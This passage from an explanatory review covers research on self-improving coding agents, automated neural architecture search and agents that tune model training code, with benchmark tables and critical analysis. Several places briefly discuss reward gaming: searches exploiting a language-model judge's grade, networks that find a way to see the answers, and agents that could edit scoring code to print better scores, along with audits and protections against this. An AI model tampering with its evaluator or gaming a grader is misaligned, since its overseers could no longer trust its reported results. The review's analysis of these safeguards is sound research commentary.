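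Zhang and colleagues then directly tested how well hyperagents could improve other agents. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards and had them improve an agent for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Each hyperagent stayed frozen while it produced 50 new graders. The researchers measured the gain in test accuracy from the first grader to the best new one.

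| What the new run started with | Median gain after 50 new graders |
|---|---|
| Original improver and original grader | 0.0 |
| Evolved improver and evolved task-solving code | 0.630 |
| Evolved improver only | 0.620 |
| Evolved task-solving code only | 0.100 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the improver. Agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine had a median gain of 0.0 in a similar test. The evolved improvers had acquired habits useful in any long series of experiments, such as keeping a table of past scores and a file of lessons. According to one entry in that file, the latest version was accepting 94% of the papers because an earlier correction had gone too far.

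This is the best evidence from any of these systems that an agent became better at improving agents, but the size of the gap is misleading. The first grader scored zero because its answers weren't in the required format, so an improver that never fixed the format got no credit for anything else it did.

The advantage also faded with time. When the improvers could keep editing themselves and the search ran for 200 iterations, the evolved hyperagents reached 0.640 and the original one reached 0.610, a difference that could be chance. The original hyperagent had apparently improved enough during the search to catch up. Starting with the evolved hyperagents saved time early on but did not clearly lead to a better grader.

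### Choosing which version to build on

The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the search picks a parent. A mediocre agent may have excellent descendants, so its own score can be a poor guide. The new rule pools the test results of each agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a *clade*. It then draws a random number for each agent from this distribution, and the agent with the highest number becomes the parent:

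Beta(κ(1 + passes), κ(1 + failures))

The draw is a plausible guess at the clade's success rate. The guesses vary widely for clades with few results, so these clades sometimes get the highest guess and are tried again. A larger κ makes the guesses vary less.

Suppose agent X passed 5 of 10 tests and its two children passed 7 and 8, while agent Y passed 6 of 10 and its children passed 2 and 3. The Darwin Gödel Machine would be more likely to pick Y, which has the better score and the same number of children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually pick X, because X's clade (the agent and its descendants) passed 20 of 30 tests and Y's passed only 11. It also keeps testing existing agents and adds a new one only when N^α is at least the number of agents in the archive, where N is the number of test results so far. If α were 0.5, an archive of ten agents would need 100 results before the search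 could add another.

Like the success-story algorithm, this rule credits a version with the results that came after it. This comes closer than a benchmark score to measuring the ability to improve. But X's descendants may have done well because X's code was easy to build on, even if X was no better than Y at writing edits. The rule can find good agents without separating these two explanations, but anyone asking whether X is a better self-improver has to separate them.

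Fu and colleagues list results for several of these methods on the full Polyglot benchmark, all with the same small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. Their own method, SIFT, appeared in September 2026.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% |
| SICA | 25.1% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 27.1% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 30.5% |
| SIFT | 31.1% |

With 225 exercises, each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so the order of the last three methods could easily change if the test were repeated. The differences in computing time are much clearer. SIFT used 224 hours of processor time, the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 347, and the Darwin Gödel Machine used about ten times as much as SIFT.

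SIFT saves time by choosing parents before their tests have finished. A language model acts as a judge and compares the code of each new agent with up to ten of the strongest existing ones. It never sees the benchmark tasks or their results. The program combines its verdicts with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn wins and losses into a ranking. The model gives each agent a strength θ, and the chance that the judge prefers agent i to agent j is

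P = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

An agent is then more likely to become a parent if it ranks well with the judge and on completed tests, and less likely if it has already had many turns. Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, whereas a test on 50 Polyglot exercises costs about $6.

SIFT reached 35.1% on the full benchmark with o3-mini solving the exercises, and three repeat runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine had reached 30.7% after making 80 new agents, while SIFT made at most 30. Fu and colleagues report SIFT's cost as $150 in one place and $86.80 in another. The $22,000 SWE-bench run is not a fair comparison for that cost. Zhang and colleagues estimate that testing an agent on 60 Polyglot exercises costs about $5, so testing all 80 of theirs would have cost at most $400, plus the cost of the edits.

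Much of SIFT's extra gain seems to come from a strong judge. The score was 29.8% without a judge, 31.6% with GPT-5-mini as the judge and 35.1% with GPT-5.4, a far stronger model than o3-mini. The judge's knowledge came from outside the agent, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this is not pure self-improvement.

An experiment on Terminal-Bench shows that the scores from a search can be a very poor measure of its progress. The search tested agents on 50 tasks, and the researchers later ran the chosen agents three times on all 89 tasks.

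| Agent | Tasks solved during the search | Average in the full tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 14 of 50 | 29.2% |
| Highest scorer, search without a judge | 19 of 50 | 29.2% |
| Highest scorer, search with a judge | 19 of 50 | 28.1% |
| Judge's favourite | 18 of 50 | 36.7% |

Both of the highest scorers had apparently gained ten points, but both gains vanished, as the earlier evidence about noise in small reported margins would predict. The judge had found real faults in the highest scorer from its own search. That agent's main new feature, a step for checking its work, was switched off by default, and its new command tool started a fresh session on every call, although it was described as remembering the last one. The agent that the judge preferred had a reliable persistent session. Each type of search ran only once, so the 7.5-point gain needs repeating, but the judge evidently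 learned something from reading the code that a single round of tests had missed.

### Learning more from each failure

In most of these systems, an edit begins with the log of one failed task, but a single failure has many possible causes. The Mendel Gödel Machine, from August 2026, keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search but often gives the agent two logs to compare. The logs may show the same agent on two different tasks, which helps to reveal a recurring weakness, or two agents from different branches of the archive attempting the same task. If one of those two agents succeeded, the other can look for what the successful agent did differently and write its own version.

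Liu and colleagues explain the expected benefit with their additive model, in which a correct change always helps. An agent has L features, of which d are wrong, and each task needs k of them to be right. The chance of solving a task is

P = ((L − d) / L)ᵏ

When the agent has 20 features, 5 of them wrong, and each task needs 3 features, it solves about 42% of its tasks. Correcting one of the wrong features raises that to 51%.

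The agent can't detect which features are wrong. Suppose it fails a task that depends on five features, one of which is faulty. If it changes one of the five, it has a 1 in 5 chance of choosing the right one. If the same fault also caused a failure on another task, and the two tasks share only two features, the chance rises to 1 in 2. In simulations, the method with comparisons found better agents, and found them faster, whenever comparisons made a correct edit more likely. When Liu and colleagues removed that advantage, the method did about as well as the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The simulations therefore show how much a better diagnosis would help, but whether comparing logs gives a better diagnosis can only be tested on real agents.

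Liu and colleagues compared the Huxley-Gödel Machine with the Mendel Gödel Machine using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, and gave each method 200 task evaluations and 24 edits. On a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, the original agent scored 68.3%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine 73.3% and the Mendel Gödel Machine 78.3%. Each score is only three tasks above the previous one, which is well within the noise. On a Polyglot subset of about the same size, they scored 50.8%, 77.9% and 93.2% respectively. Liu and colleagues say the full benchmark gave the same result.

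Noise can't explain a 42-point rise, but a shortcut in the test might, and the best way to check is to run the agent on other tests. The Polyglot agent from the Mendel search raised the score from 16.7% to 26.7% on part of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks, and from 41.7% to 55.0% on a multilingual version of SWE-bench. The agent from the Huxley search scored 13.3% and 43.3% on these tests, so its changes were of little use outside Polyglot.

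The contribution of each kind of comparison is harder to judge. On the Polyglot subset, the score fell from 93.2% to 79.7% without comparisons of one agent across tasks and to 74.6% without comparisons between agents. But the search that scored 74.6% still compared each agent across tasks, and it did slightly worse than the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which makes neither kind of comparison. The two kinds may work well only together, or the scores may vary a lot between runs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could run only a few repeats.

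Even if comparing logs does produce better edits, that improvement came from the people who designed the search. The same is true of the Huxley-Gödel Machine's choice of parents and of SIFT's judge. Each made self-modification more efficient by changing a part of the system that the agents couldn't edit. If an agent came up with comparing logs by itself, that would be much stronger evidence of recursive improvement.

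### What the base model contributes

The same harness can help one model a lot and another hardly at all. Zhang and colleagues swapped the models in their finished SWE-bench agent. With o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0% for the original agent to 33.0%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it rose from 19.0% to 59.5%. This newer Claude model had done no better than its predecessor in the original harness, so the new tools apparently let it use an ability that it couldn't use there. The finished Polyglot agent scored 16.5 points higher than the original with o3-mini, but only about 1 point higher with each of the two Claude models. Zhang and colleagues take all of these results as signs that the improvements generalise across models, but the two 1-point gains are weak evidence for that.

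Newer models can also outperform a harness that took weeks to evolve. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 68.3% on a subset of SWE-bench Verified before the Mendel search made any changes, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine finished at 50.0%. The two tests used different subsets and different starting agents, but the size of the gap suggests that a year of progress in base models raised scores at least as much as 80 rounds of self-modification.

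In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) looked for the point where a better harness stops helping. One frozen model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, played text-based games, rewrote its own harness and revised the strategy it used for the rewriting. Its score, a percentage measure of progress in each game, rose by 39.3 points in BabyAI, 33.0 in Crafter, 25.0 in TextWorld and 15.0 in MiniHack. It didn't rise in NLE, a version of the difficult game NetHack. Zhou attributes this to two limits. The model has to be able to play the game reasonably well, and the scores have to change enough to show which rewrites help, which they don't if the agent always dies early.

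The model could reason at length while it rewrote the harness but not while it played. This makes the harness's contribution easier to see, but it may also make the gains larger than in ordinary use, because the harness could store conclusions the model would otherwise have reached by thinking during the game.

If the base model sets the limit, the obvious next step is to train it, which SIA (May 2026) tries to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the logs and decides whether to rewrite the harness or train the agent's model, gpt-oss-120b, with reinforcement learning. It also picks the training method. In all three tasks, Claude worked on the harness until progress stalled and then switched to training.

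Training had its largest effect on a task that asked for fast code for an operation used in predicting protein structures. Harness changes reduced the running time from about 14,300 microseconds to 12,483. Training then reduced it to 1,017, faster than the previous best result of 1,161. The aim is to find one fast program, so this task needs held-out cases less than the legal task does, as long as the timing is accurate and the program gives correct answers.

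On the remaining task, cleaning up noisy measurements of gene activity, harness changes raised the score from 0.048 to 0.241, and training then raised it to 0.289. Hebbar and colleagues argue that training gives the model knowledge that no harness could provide. Yet the improvement they highlight was two lines of code that removed negative values and rounded the rest to whole numbers. Any programmer could have added these lines to the harness, although the harness search didn't find them. SIA also had no control that used the training budget for a longer harness search, and none that trained the model without first changing the harness.

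SIA's trained model gets better at its task, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose weights stay fixed, makes the decisions about how to improve. The Gödel machines, the hyperagents and Zhou's system also use a fixed model to write the edits, so that model is as capable on the last round as on the first. Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2025 that an agent could rewrite its own training code and produce a new base model for itself, but they left this for later work because training such a model takes so much computation.

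## Can automated search find better neural network architectures?

An agent that rewrites its own code still runs on a neural network that somebody else designed. *Neural architecture search* changes the layout of the network itself, and has to train each candidate from scratch. Doing that thousands of times at the size of a commercial language model would be too expensive, so these searches train small networks for a short time, in the hope that the best designs will still outperform the others when scaled up.

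### From NEAT to random search

NEAT, which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002, evolves neural networks by gradually adding structure. It starts with networks that connect the inputs directly to the outputs. A mutation can then change a weight, add a connection or insert a new node into an existing connection. A new node often lowers the score until the weights around it have adjusted, so NEAT makes networks compete mainly with others of similar structure. This gives new parts time to become useful, unlike a loop that keeps only immediate improvements.

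In 2017, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le used reinforcement learning to train one network to propose layouts for another. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, credit them with the first search of this kind to match hand-designed networks, though it took a very large amount of computation. *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) lists figures for later searches. NASNet, a 2018 search by reinforcement learning, took 2,000 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), and AmoebaNet, a 2019 evolutionary search, took 3,150. The networks they found misclassified 2.65% and 2.55% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. DARTS cut the search to 4 GPU-days by training a single large network that contained all the options, and the network it found misclassified 2.76%.

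People had chosen the building blocks for all of these searches. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar picked layouts at random from the same space that DARTS used, to test how much the search method contributed. Random search had an error of 2.85%, 0.09 percentage points worse than DARTS, and either figure could vary by about that much between training runs. The low error apparently came mostly from the choice of building blocks. A search method therefore deserves much credit only if it beats random search over the same blocks.

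Architectures designed by people had a similar problem. In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google rebuilt many published modifications of the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, in one shared codebase. Most of the modifications made no meaningful difference. Most of those that helped were either minor changes or had been developed in that same codebase. When an architecture performs better in its inventors' code, the improvement may come from something else in that code.

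### ASI-Arch

Language models can write a new architecture directly as code, so the search no longer needs a fixed set of building blocks. The best-known attempt at this is ASI-Arch, from July 2025. Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025) described it as the first demonstration of "artificial superintelligence for AI research". They called their paper *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, after AlphaGo, the Go program whose unexpected Move 37 helped it beat a champion in 2016, but have since changed the title.

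ASI-Arch searches for better forms of *linear attention*. A standard Transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. A network with linear attention instead updates a fixed-size memory as it reads, so the work grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but the memory can't hold everything. The search started from DeltaNet, a human-designed network that can correct what it has already stored.

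Each cycle begins with research. A language model is given one design, drawn at random from the ten with the highest scores, and four more from the next forty as sources of ideas. It also receives summaries of earlier experiments and findings from research papers. It explains a change and writes the code for it. Another model rejects proposals that are too similar to earlier ones, and a further check makes sure the network can't look ahead at the tokens it must predict.

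The system then trains the new network. If the code fails, the model gets the error log and has to fix the code. Another model analyses the results, and the system stores the design and the analysis for later cycles. The system updates its list of the top 50 designs after every 50 results.

The list depends on this score:

Fitness = ⅓ × [σ(Δ loss) + σ(Δ benchmark) + J]

The first two terms measure improvement over the baseline in training loss (how badly the network predicts the next token) and benchmark results. The function σ maps each to a number between 0 and 1, so one extreme result can't dominate. J is a grade from another language model for qualities such as originality, complexity and correctness.

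The judge's scale gives DeltaNet 5 points and Gated DeltaNet, its human-designed successor, 10. Raising a candidate's grade from 5 to 10 adds 0.19 to its fitness even if every measurement stays the same. Liu, Nan and colleagues added the grade to discourage designs that merely exploit the benchmarks, but the search can exploit the grade too. *A Breif Look Into An Automated Architecture*, a post that the forum LessWrong rejected for insufficient quality, makes the fair point that a well-worded explanation might earn a design a better grade, and that the paper doesn't show that the judge is consistent. A better safeguard is the rule that discards any network whose loss is more than 10% below the baseline's, since such a network has probably found a way to see the answers.

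Candidates pass through three sizes:

| Stage | Parameters (weights) | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 20 million | 1 billion | 50 |
| First check | 340 million | 1 billion | 3 |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 12 |

The system ran 1,773 experiments over 20,000 GPU-hours, and Liu, Nan and colleagues report 105 of the designs (106 in the original version) as state of the art for linear attention. In the first check, all 105 beat Gated DeltaNet on the average of seven benchmarks, by 0.27 to 2.48 points. Only five went on to the final test, where the best scored 0.97 points above DeltaNet, and Mamba2, an efficient human design of a different type, scored 0.34 above it. These figures have no error bars, so the new design's 0.63-point lead over Mamba2 is weak evidence that it is better.

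The new designs are also slower and use more memory, which matters because efficiency is the main reason to use linear attention. At 1.3 billion parameters, DeltaNet processed 5,063 tokens per second in training, while the five finalists processed between 3,426 and 4,168. The finalists needed 16 to 23 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 11 for DeltaNet, and processed prompts at about half its speed. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, but given the same training time, DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more text than the finalists, which might have been enough to close a one-point gap.

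The original paper's boldest claim, a "scaling law for scientific discovery", rests on a graph in which the number of state-of-the-art designs rises in a straight line with computing time. But any search that succeeds at a steady rate produces a straight line. About one experiment in 17 led to one of the 105 state-of-the-art designs, and drawing designs at random from a space where one in 17 passes would give the same graph. The graph also counts only how many designs passed a fixed standard, not whether later ones were better. In a later rerun, the best fitness reached 2.35 out of 3 within the first 20 results, and no design beat it until after the hundredth.

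Little in the successful designs resembles Move 37. They relied mainly on two standard components, gates (which control how much of a signal passes through) and convolutions (which mix neighbouring tokens). Liu, Nan and colleagues used a model to trace the sources of the ideas in the 105 designs, and it attributed 49% to research papers, 45% to the system's own experiments and 7% to original thinking. ASI-Arch is better understood as a fast way to recombine and test known ideas. This can still be useful, as rules distilled from the 105 designs raised the average score of GLA, another form of linear attention, by 2.05 points at 340 million parameters, though they added only 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for a third design.

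### What the language model adds

Jeong, Kim and Kim describe AgentNAS, a system that divides the work between a language model and an older method, evolutionary search. Comparing the two shows more clearly which part of the work a language model does well. First, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposes complete networks and uses their results to propose more, for up to 160 tests. It then divides the best network into as many as 20 slots, such as one for each group of layers, and writes up to eight alternative modules for each slot. Finally, an ordinary evolutionary search tries combinations of these modules, with up to 160 more tests.

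This division helps with interactions between modules because the evolutionary search checks combinations of modules systematically, which a language model that writes one complete network after another never does. But the search needs a limited set of options, which people previously had to design for every new task.

AgentNAS had the best result on 11 of 17 tasks. Before any evolutionary search, the language model's own design beat the best published result on 10. The following table gives the test errors for five tasks, in per cent. The "published network" is a standard human design, and the second column gives the error when AgentNAS builds its slots around that network instead of designing its own.

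| Task | Published network | Slot search on published network | Language model's design | Language model's design plus slot search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical (photographs projected onto a sphere) | 71.65 | 53.51 | 45.08 | 38.71 |
| CIFARTile (four photographs in one image) | 52.87 | 21.99 | 11.20 | 8.48 |
| Chesseract (results of chess games) | 40.65 | 40.19 | 33.84 | 31.39 |
| Language (telling languages apart) | 7.40 | 3.35 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
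| NinaPro (hand gestures from muscle signals) | 7.13 | 6.68 | 8.35 | 8.04 |

The methods in the second and third columns had the same budget, and the language model's design did better on four of the five tasks. The model also chose the training settings, but these account for only a minor part of the gain. When Jeong and colleagues kept the model's first network for Spherical and let the model tune only the settings, the error fell from 77.3% to 68.4%, still far above 45.1%.

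The last column is less convincing because it comes from a single run with twice the budget. Jeong and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times on these tasks and one other. The slot search lowered the average error on Spherical from 47.4% to 45.2%, so the 6.4-point gain in the table was largely luck. It also gave statistically significant gains on CIFARTile and Chesseract, but the average error rose slightly on the other three tasks. With a Bonferroni correction for six tests, only the Chesseract gain would remain significant. A separate comparison with equal budgets tested what to do once the language model's proposals had stopped bringing improvements. Switching to the slot search worked better than requesting more proposals in several cases but not all.

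The slots themselves were valuable, since picking modules at random did about as well as evolution, with each method winning on three tasks. On CIFARTile, random search had an error of 11.3% after 160 picks from the language model's slots, compared with 69.1% after 1,000 picks from *einspace*, a very broad space built from basic operations. As in Li and Talwalkar's experiment, the choice of options mattered more than the search method, but here a language model chose the options. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, designed good networks but wrote some defective modules, and the slot search then made its networks worse on five of the six tasks.

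EvoTreeNAD starts without an existing network and has no separate search stage. It keeps a family tree of every architecture it has tested. To choose a design to modify, it starts at the root and moves down whenever the current design already has its full number of children. At each step it picks the child with the highest average of top scores, taken from that child and all its descendants. One language model then proposes a change to the chosen design, and another writes the code.

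Suppose one family has scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and another has 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. The second has the better average, 0.55 against 0.50. But the top half of the first family averages 0.85, so EvoTreeNAD would develop the first. This makes sense when the aim is to find one excellent network, because the search can discard the failures. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, by contrast, counts every failure against the family.

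On CIFAR-10, EvoTreeNAD's best network had an error of 2.05%, and the search took 0.63 GPU-days. ProxylessNAS, a conventional search from 2019, had already reached 2.08% with a smaller network, so seven years of progress has reduced the compute needed for the search much more than the error. A smaller EvoTreeNAD network is more impressive, with an error of 2.38% and about two-thirds as many parameters as the DARTS network. However, the older figures come from other papers, which used their own training methods.

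Yu and colleagues also compared four ways of using the same language model, each in three runs of 100 designs:

| Method | Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Write 100 separate networks | 96.71% |
| Always build on the best new child | 96.77% |
| Family tree, average of all scores | 96.32% |
| Family tree, average of top scores | 97.25% |

All three runs with the top-score rule beat all nine other runs. If the methods were equally good, that would happen by chance once in 220 such experiments. The family tree therefore seems to help, but asking the model for 100 unrelated networks came within 0.54 points of it. Every method used a language model, so the experiment can't show how much better the model is than an older source of proposals. The results do suggest that most of the performance came from what the language model had already learned about good networks and from the shared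 training method.

### From small models to large ones

The EvoTreeNAD networks for CIFAR in the published comparison have at most 8 million parameters, and AgentNAS trained each of its networks on one graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory. Neither system's designs have been shown to work in a large language model. The results may not carry over, because a small, short test favors designs that learn fastest at that size.

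The search in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) scored image networks after one pass through the training data. Networks with attention did poorly because attention learns slowly at first, and the best design from an attention-based starting point had no attention left. The paper presents this as a sign that the method isn't biased towards fashionable components. But a search with the same scoring would probably also have removed attention from a network that needed it when trained for longer.

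A proposer that learns from such scores may pick up the same bias. In *From Memorization to Creativity*, Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026) trained a language model for 22 rounds on its own most successful designs, making this one of the few loops in which the proposer's own weights change. They scored each design by its accuracy after one pass through CIFAR-10, and the average rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the eighteenth. But they never trained the networks fully, so the model may only have learned to design networks that learn quickly early in training.

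In a rough check of ASI-Arch's published results, benchmark scores from small models were little help in finding the designs that did best at a larger size. At 20 million parameters, the ten designs with the highest scores were 2.6 to 4.1 points ahead of Gated DeltaNet. At 340 million, their average lead was about 1.4 points, the same as the average for all 105 designs. The best design at the larger size had been only 0.4 points ahead at the smaller one. Part of the reason is noise, since the small models answered only 500 questions per benchmark. All 105 designs had already passed the first stage, so these figures don't measure how well that stage removed bad ones.

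A better test compares architectures at several sizes and looks at the trend. The usual tool is a *scaling law*, a formula fitted to the results of small runs that predicts the loss of a larger one:

L(C) = L∞ + α × C^(−γ)

Here C is the amount of training computation, and L∞ is the loss that would remain no matter how much computation the run used. The exponent γ determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as C grows.

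Suppose architectures X and Y both have an L∞ of 2. X has an α of 1.5 and a γ of 0.10, while Y has an α of 1.6 and a γ of 0.13. If C is 1 in the smallest test, X has a loss of 3.50 and Y has a loss of 3.60, so a search that used only that test would keep X. With 100 times as much computation, X has a loss of 2.95 and Y has a loss of 2.88. The search would have discarded the better architecture for any run that uses more than about nine times as much computation as the test.

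ArchSpace (November 2026), a public platform for architecture research, bases its comparisons on this idea. In *ArchSpace*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that academic papers often compare architectures at a single small size, which can't show whether an improvement will last at larger scales. On their platform, a new design and its baseline first train with five different amounts of computation, the largest 100 times the smallest. Both then train at about 1 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens, followed by 10 billion tokens of longer texts. Researchers may compare the models only at the end of each training stage, because their ranking can reverse as the learning rate falls.

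The platform also lets researchers tune the learning rate and batch size separately for the new design. This tuning can matter as much as the range of sizes, because settings that suit the baseline may make a good design look bad. But it also means a thorough comparison takes much more compute, and few search loops could run one for every candidate.

Some studies have tested the best designs from their searches at a larger size. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), a system that searches for architectures, training data and training algorithms, trained five of its linear attention designs at about 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. It also evaluated them on six test sets that were not used in the search.

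Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, used a similar final test with stricter rules. Sixteen agents, all running on GPT-6 Astra, proposed changes to GDN2, a successor to Gated DeltaNet. Each agent had a written background in a different field, such as dynamical systems. Every candidate was trained with the same amount of computation, so a design that needed more computation per token was trained on less text. Each training step also had to take less than 1.2 times as long as GDN2's. Several of ASI-Arch's finalists would have failed a similar limit relative to DeltaNet.

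After 80 rounds with models of 150 million parameters, the researchers trained the best design at 1.3 billion parameters on roughly 100 billion tokens. The design adds a second, simpler memory to the one in GDN2. It beat GDN2 in every category they tested, including language modelling, common-sense reasoning and finding information in long texts. This test used about 77 tokens per parameter and is much stronger evidence than ASI-Arch's final test, but it covers only one design and a less than ninefold increase in size. When the search optimised only language modelling, its improvements carried over less consistently to the other tests. Measuring several abilities may therefore help a search avoid designs that are good at only one thing.

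Linear attention is already used in large models. Qwen3.5, a family of open language models, has three layers of Gated DeltaNet for every layer of full attention. Gated DeltaNet is the human design that all 105 of ASI-Arch's designs beat at 340 million parameters. The published tests from these searches all used models far smaller than frontier models. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has adopted one of the designs because, as Wang and colleagues point out, companies rarely report which architectural ideas they tried, which they dropped and why.

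## Can AI agents improve the code that trains models?

A suitable graphics processor can train a small language model in minutes. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released Autoresearch, which lets an AI agent improve the training code overnight.

### Five minutes and one number

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) has three important files. The first prepares the training text and contains the evaluator, and the agent must not edit it. The second contains the network, the training loop and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains the agent's instructions, which a person writes.

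The agent edits the training file and trains a new model from scratch for exactly five minutes. The evaluator measures how well the model predicts text that wasn't in its training data. If the score is better than the baseline's, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the old file and tries something else. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 a night.

The score is *validation bits per byte*:

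bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

The total loss is the sum of −ln p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. Dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits. A model whose predictions work out to a probability of one half per byte scores 1, and lower scores are better. Because the formula measures loss per byte, the agent can compare models that divide text into tokens differently.

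The agent must not be able to edit the scoring code, since it could then make the code print a better score. The public version of autoresearch protects the scoring code mainly by telling the agent not to modify it. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) runs a similar loop on several tasks with stricter protection. It measures every score outside the files that agents can edit, and on its version of Karpathy's task it also audits the edits for attempts to tamper with the evaluator.

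The fixed training time penalizes slow candidates, which the equal amounts of text in ASI-Arch do not. Suppose the baseline completes 1,000 training steps in five minutes. A change that makes each step take 10% longer leaves time for only about 909, so the model must learn more from each step to match the baseline. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of nine agents working on Karpathy's task kept seven changes. Some allowed more steps in the five minutes, some added parameters, and others made each step more effective.

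The disadvantage is that the loop, like a short architecture search, favours whatever learns quickly at first, and the recipe it finds suits one machine. The right batch size (how much text the model processes before each update of its weights) also depends on the size of the model. nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the record of Karpathy's open project for training small language models, reports that a batch of half a million tokens suited a 12-layer model, but a 26-layer one did better with a million.

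### Twenty changes, 11 per cent

Karpathy's best-known result came from running a private version of autoresearch on a 12-layer nanochat model for two days. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements.

Karpathy then applied the changes to a 24-layer model. The nanochat project measures progress by how long eight H100 GPUs take to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a set of 22 tests. That time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, about 11%. If the 20 changes contributed equally, each reduced the training time by about 0.6%, since 0.994²⁰ is about 0.89.

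The commands for the two runs are identical except that the newer model trained on 8.7 tokens per parameter instead of 9.5, which is 8.4% less text. So most of the saving came from the newer model learning more from each token, and the rest presumably came from processing tokens faster.

The agent mostly found problems that Karpathy had overlooked while tuning the code by hand. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a blog post about his announcement, lists the larger ones. The attention mechanism lacked a multiplier, so it spread attention too thinly. In some layers, attention covered too little of the preceding text. One group of weights had no regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values. The agent also adjusted the optimiser's settings, the schedule for shrinking the weights during training, and the weights' starting values. Karpathy considered the improvements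 real but not groundbreaking research.

In a second round, he told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a similar project. The agent again did a lot of tuning but also added some new architectural features that helped, and the time fell to 1.65 hours.

The improvement from the first round is unlikely to be noise. Seven identical runs of the previous version scored between 0.251 and 0.268 on the 22 tests, and three fell below GPT-2's 0.2565. Five runs with the agent's changes averaged 0.269, and their validation loss was also slightly lower. Single five-minute experiments are less reliable. After another overnight session, Karpathy noted that the gain from a warm-up setting did not reproduce and that a particular random seed did not help.

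nanochat describes the changes as carrying over easily to the larger model, but the record run tested them all together, so some of the 20 may do nothing there or even slow it down. The company Prime Intellect ran agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, and then removed the accepted components one at a time. In its most thorough round, this improved the record by about 20 training steps, because some components had been doing harm.

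Shortly before the agent's run, people had made a much larger improvement. The time fell 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02, mainly because Karpathy switched to a dataset that another contributor had found to work well. He had tried other datasets many times without success. An agent in the public version of autoresearch could not have made this change, because the code that supplies the data is in the protected file. Protecting more of the code makes the score easier to trust but prevents agents from making some of the best improvements.

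### Does the agent beat ordinary search?

Kahn reports that some critics saw autoresearch as a rediscovery of AutoML, the older practice of tuning models by automated trial and error. Karpathy replied that neural architecture search, one branch of AutoML, was "totally useless by comparison" with a language model that writes arbitrary code and learns from its experiments.

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, compared the two approaches on Karpathy's task. *Hyperparameters* are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate and the number of layers. The researchers extracted 14 of them from the training file and set a range for each. Most methods had to choose values within those ranges, but one agent could rewrite the whole file, as in autoresearch. Each method had 24 hours of training time in five-minute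 runs, and the researchers repeated every search three times.

The older methods differ in how they use past results. Random search ignores them. TPE sorts the earlier trials into good and bad ones and proposes values that are more typical of the good ones. CMA-ES draws candidates from a cloud of possible settings, which it moves and reshapes towards the better results. SMAC uses decision trees to predict which settings will do well. These are the average best scores, in bits per byte, from a starting score of about 0.991:

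| Method | Best score | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES with suggestions from Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Agent editing code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Agent editing code, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Agent editing code, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 | 3% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Agent choosing the 14 settings, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 | 1% |

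Ferreira and colleagues conclude that letting an agent edit the code narrows the gap to the classical methods but doesn't close it. That seems too strong for Opus 4.6, which finished 0.0002 behind TPE. Results from either method typically varied by about ten times that much from one search to the next, so it is fairer to call this a tie. However, TPE needs no large language model, and the 24 hours did not include the time the language models spent writing.

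The agents in this study also had no tools and could not look up papers, whereas Karpathy says his agent had access to the internet. But the classical methods benefited from human choices, because the researchers set the ranges and Karpathy had already separated out the 14 settings as named constants.

The agent restricted to those settings hardly improved on its starting point. It rarely ran out of memory, but only because it stayed close to the original values, with an average step about a seventh as large as TPE's. A language model that has read many training recipes may tend to make only small changes to a sensible one.

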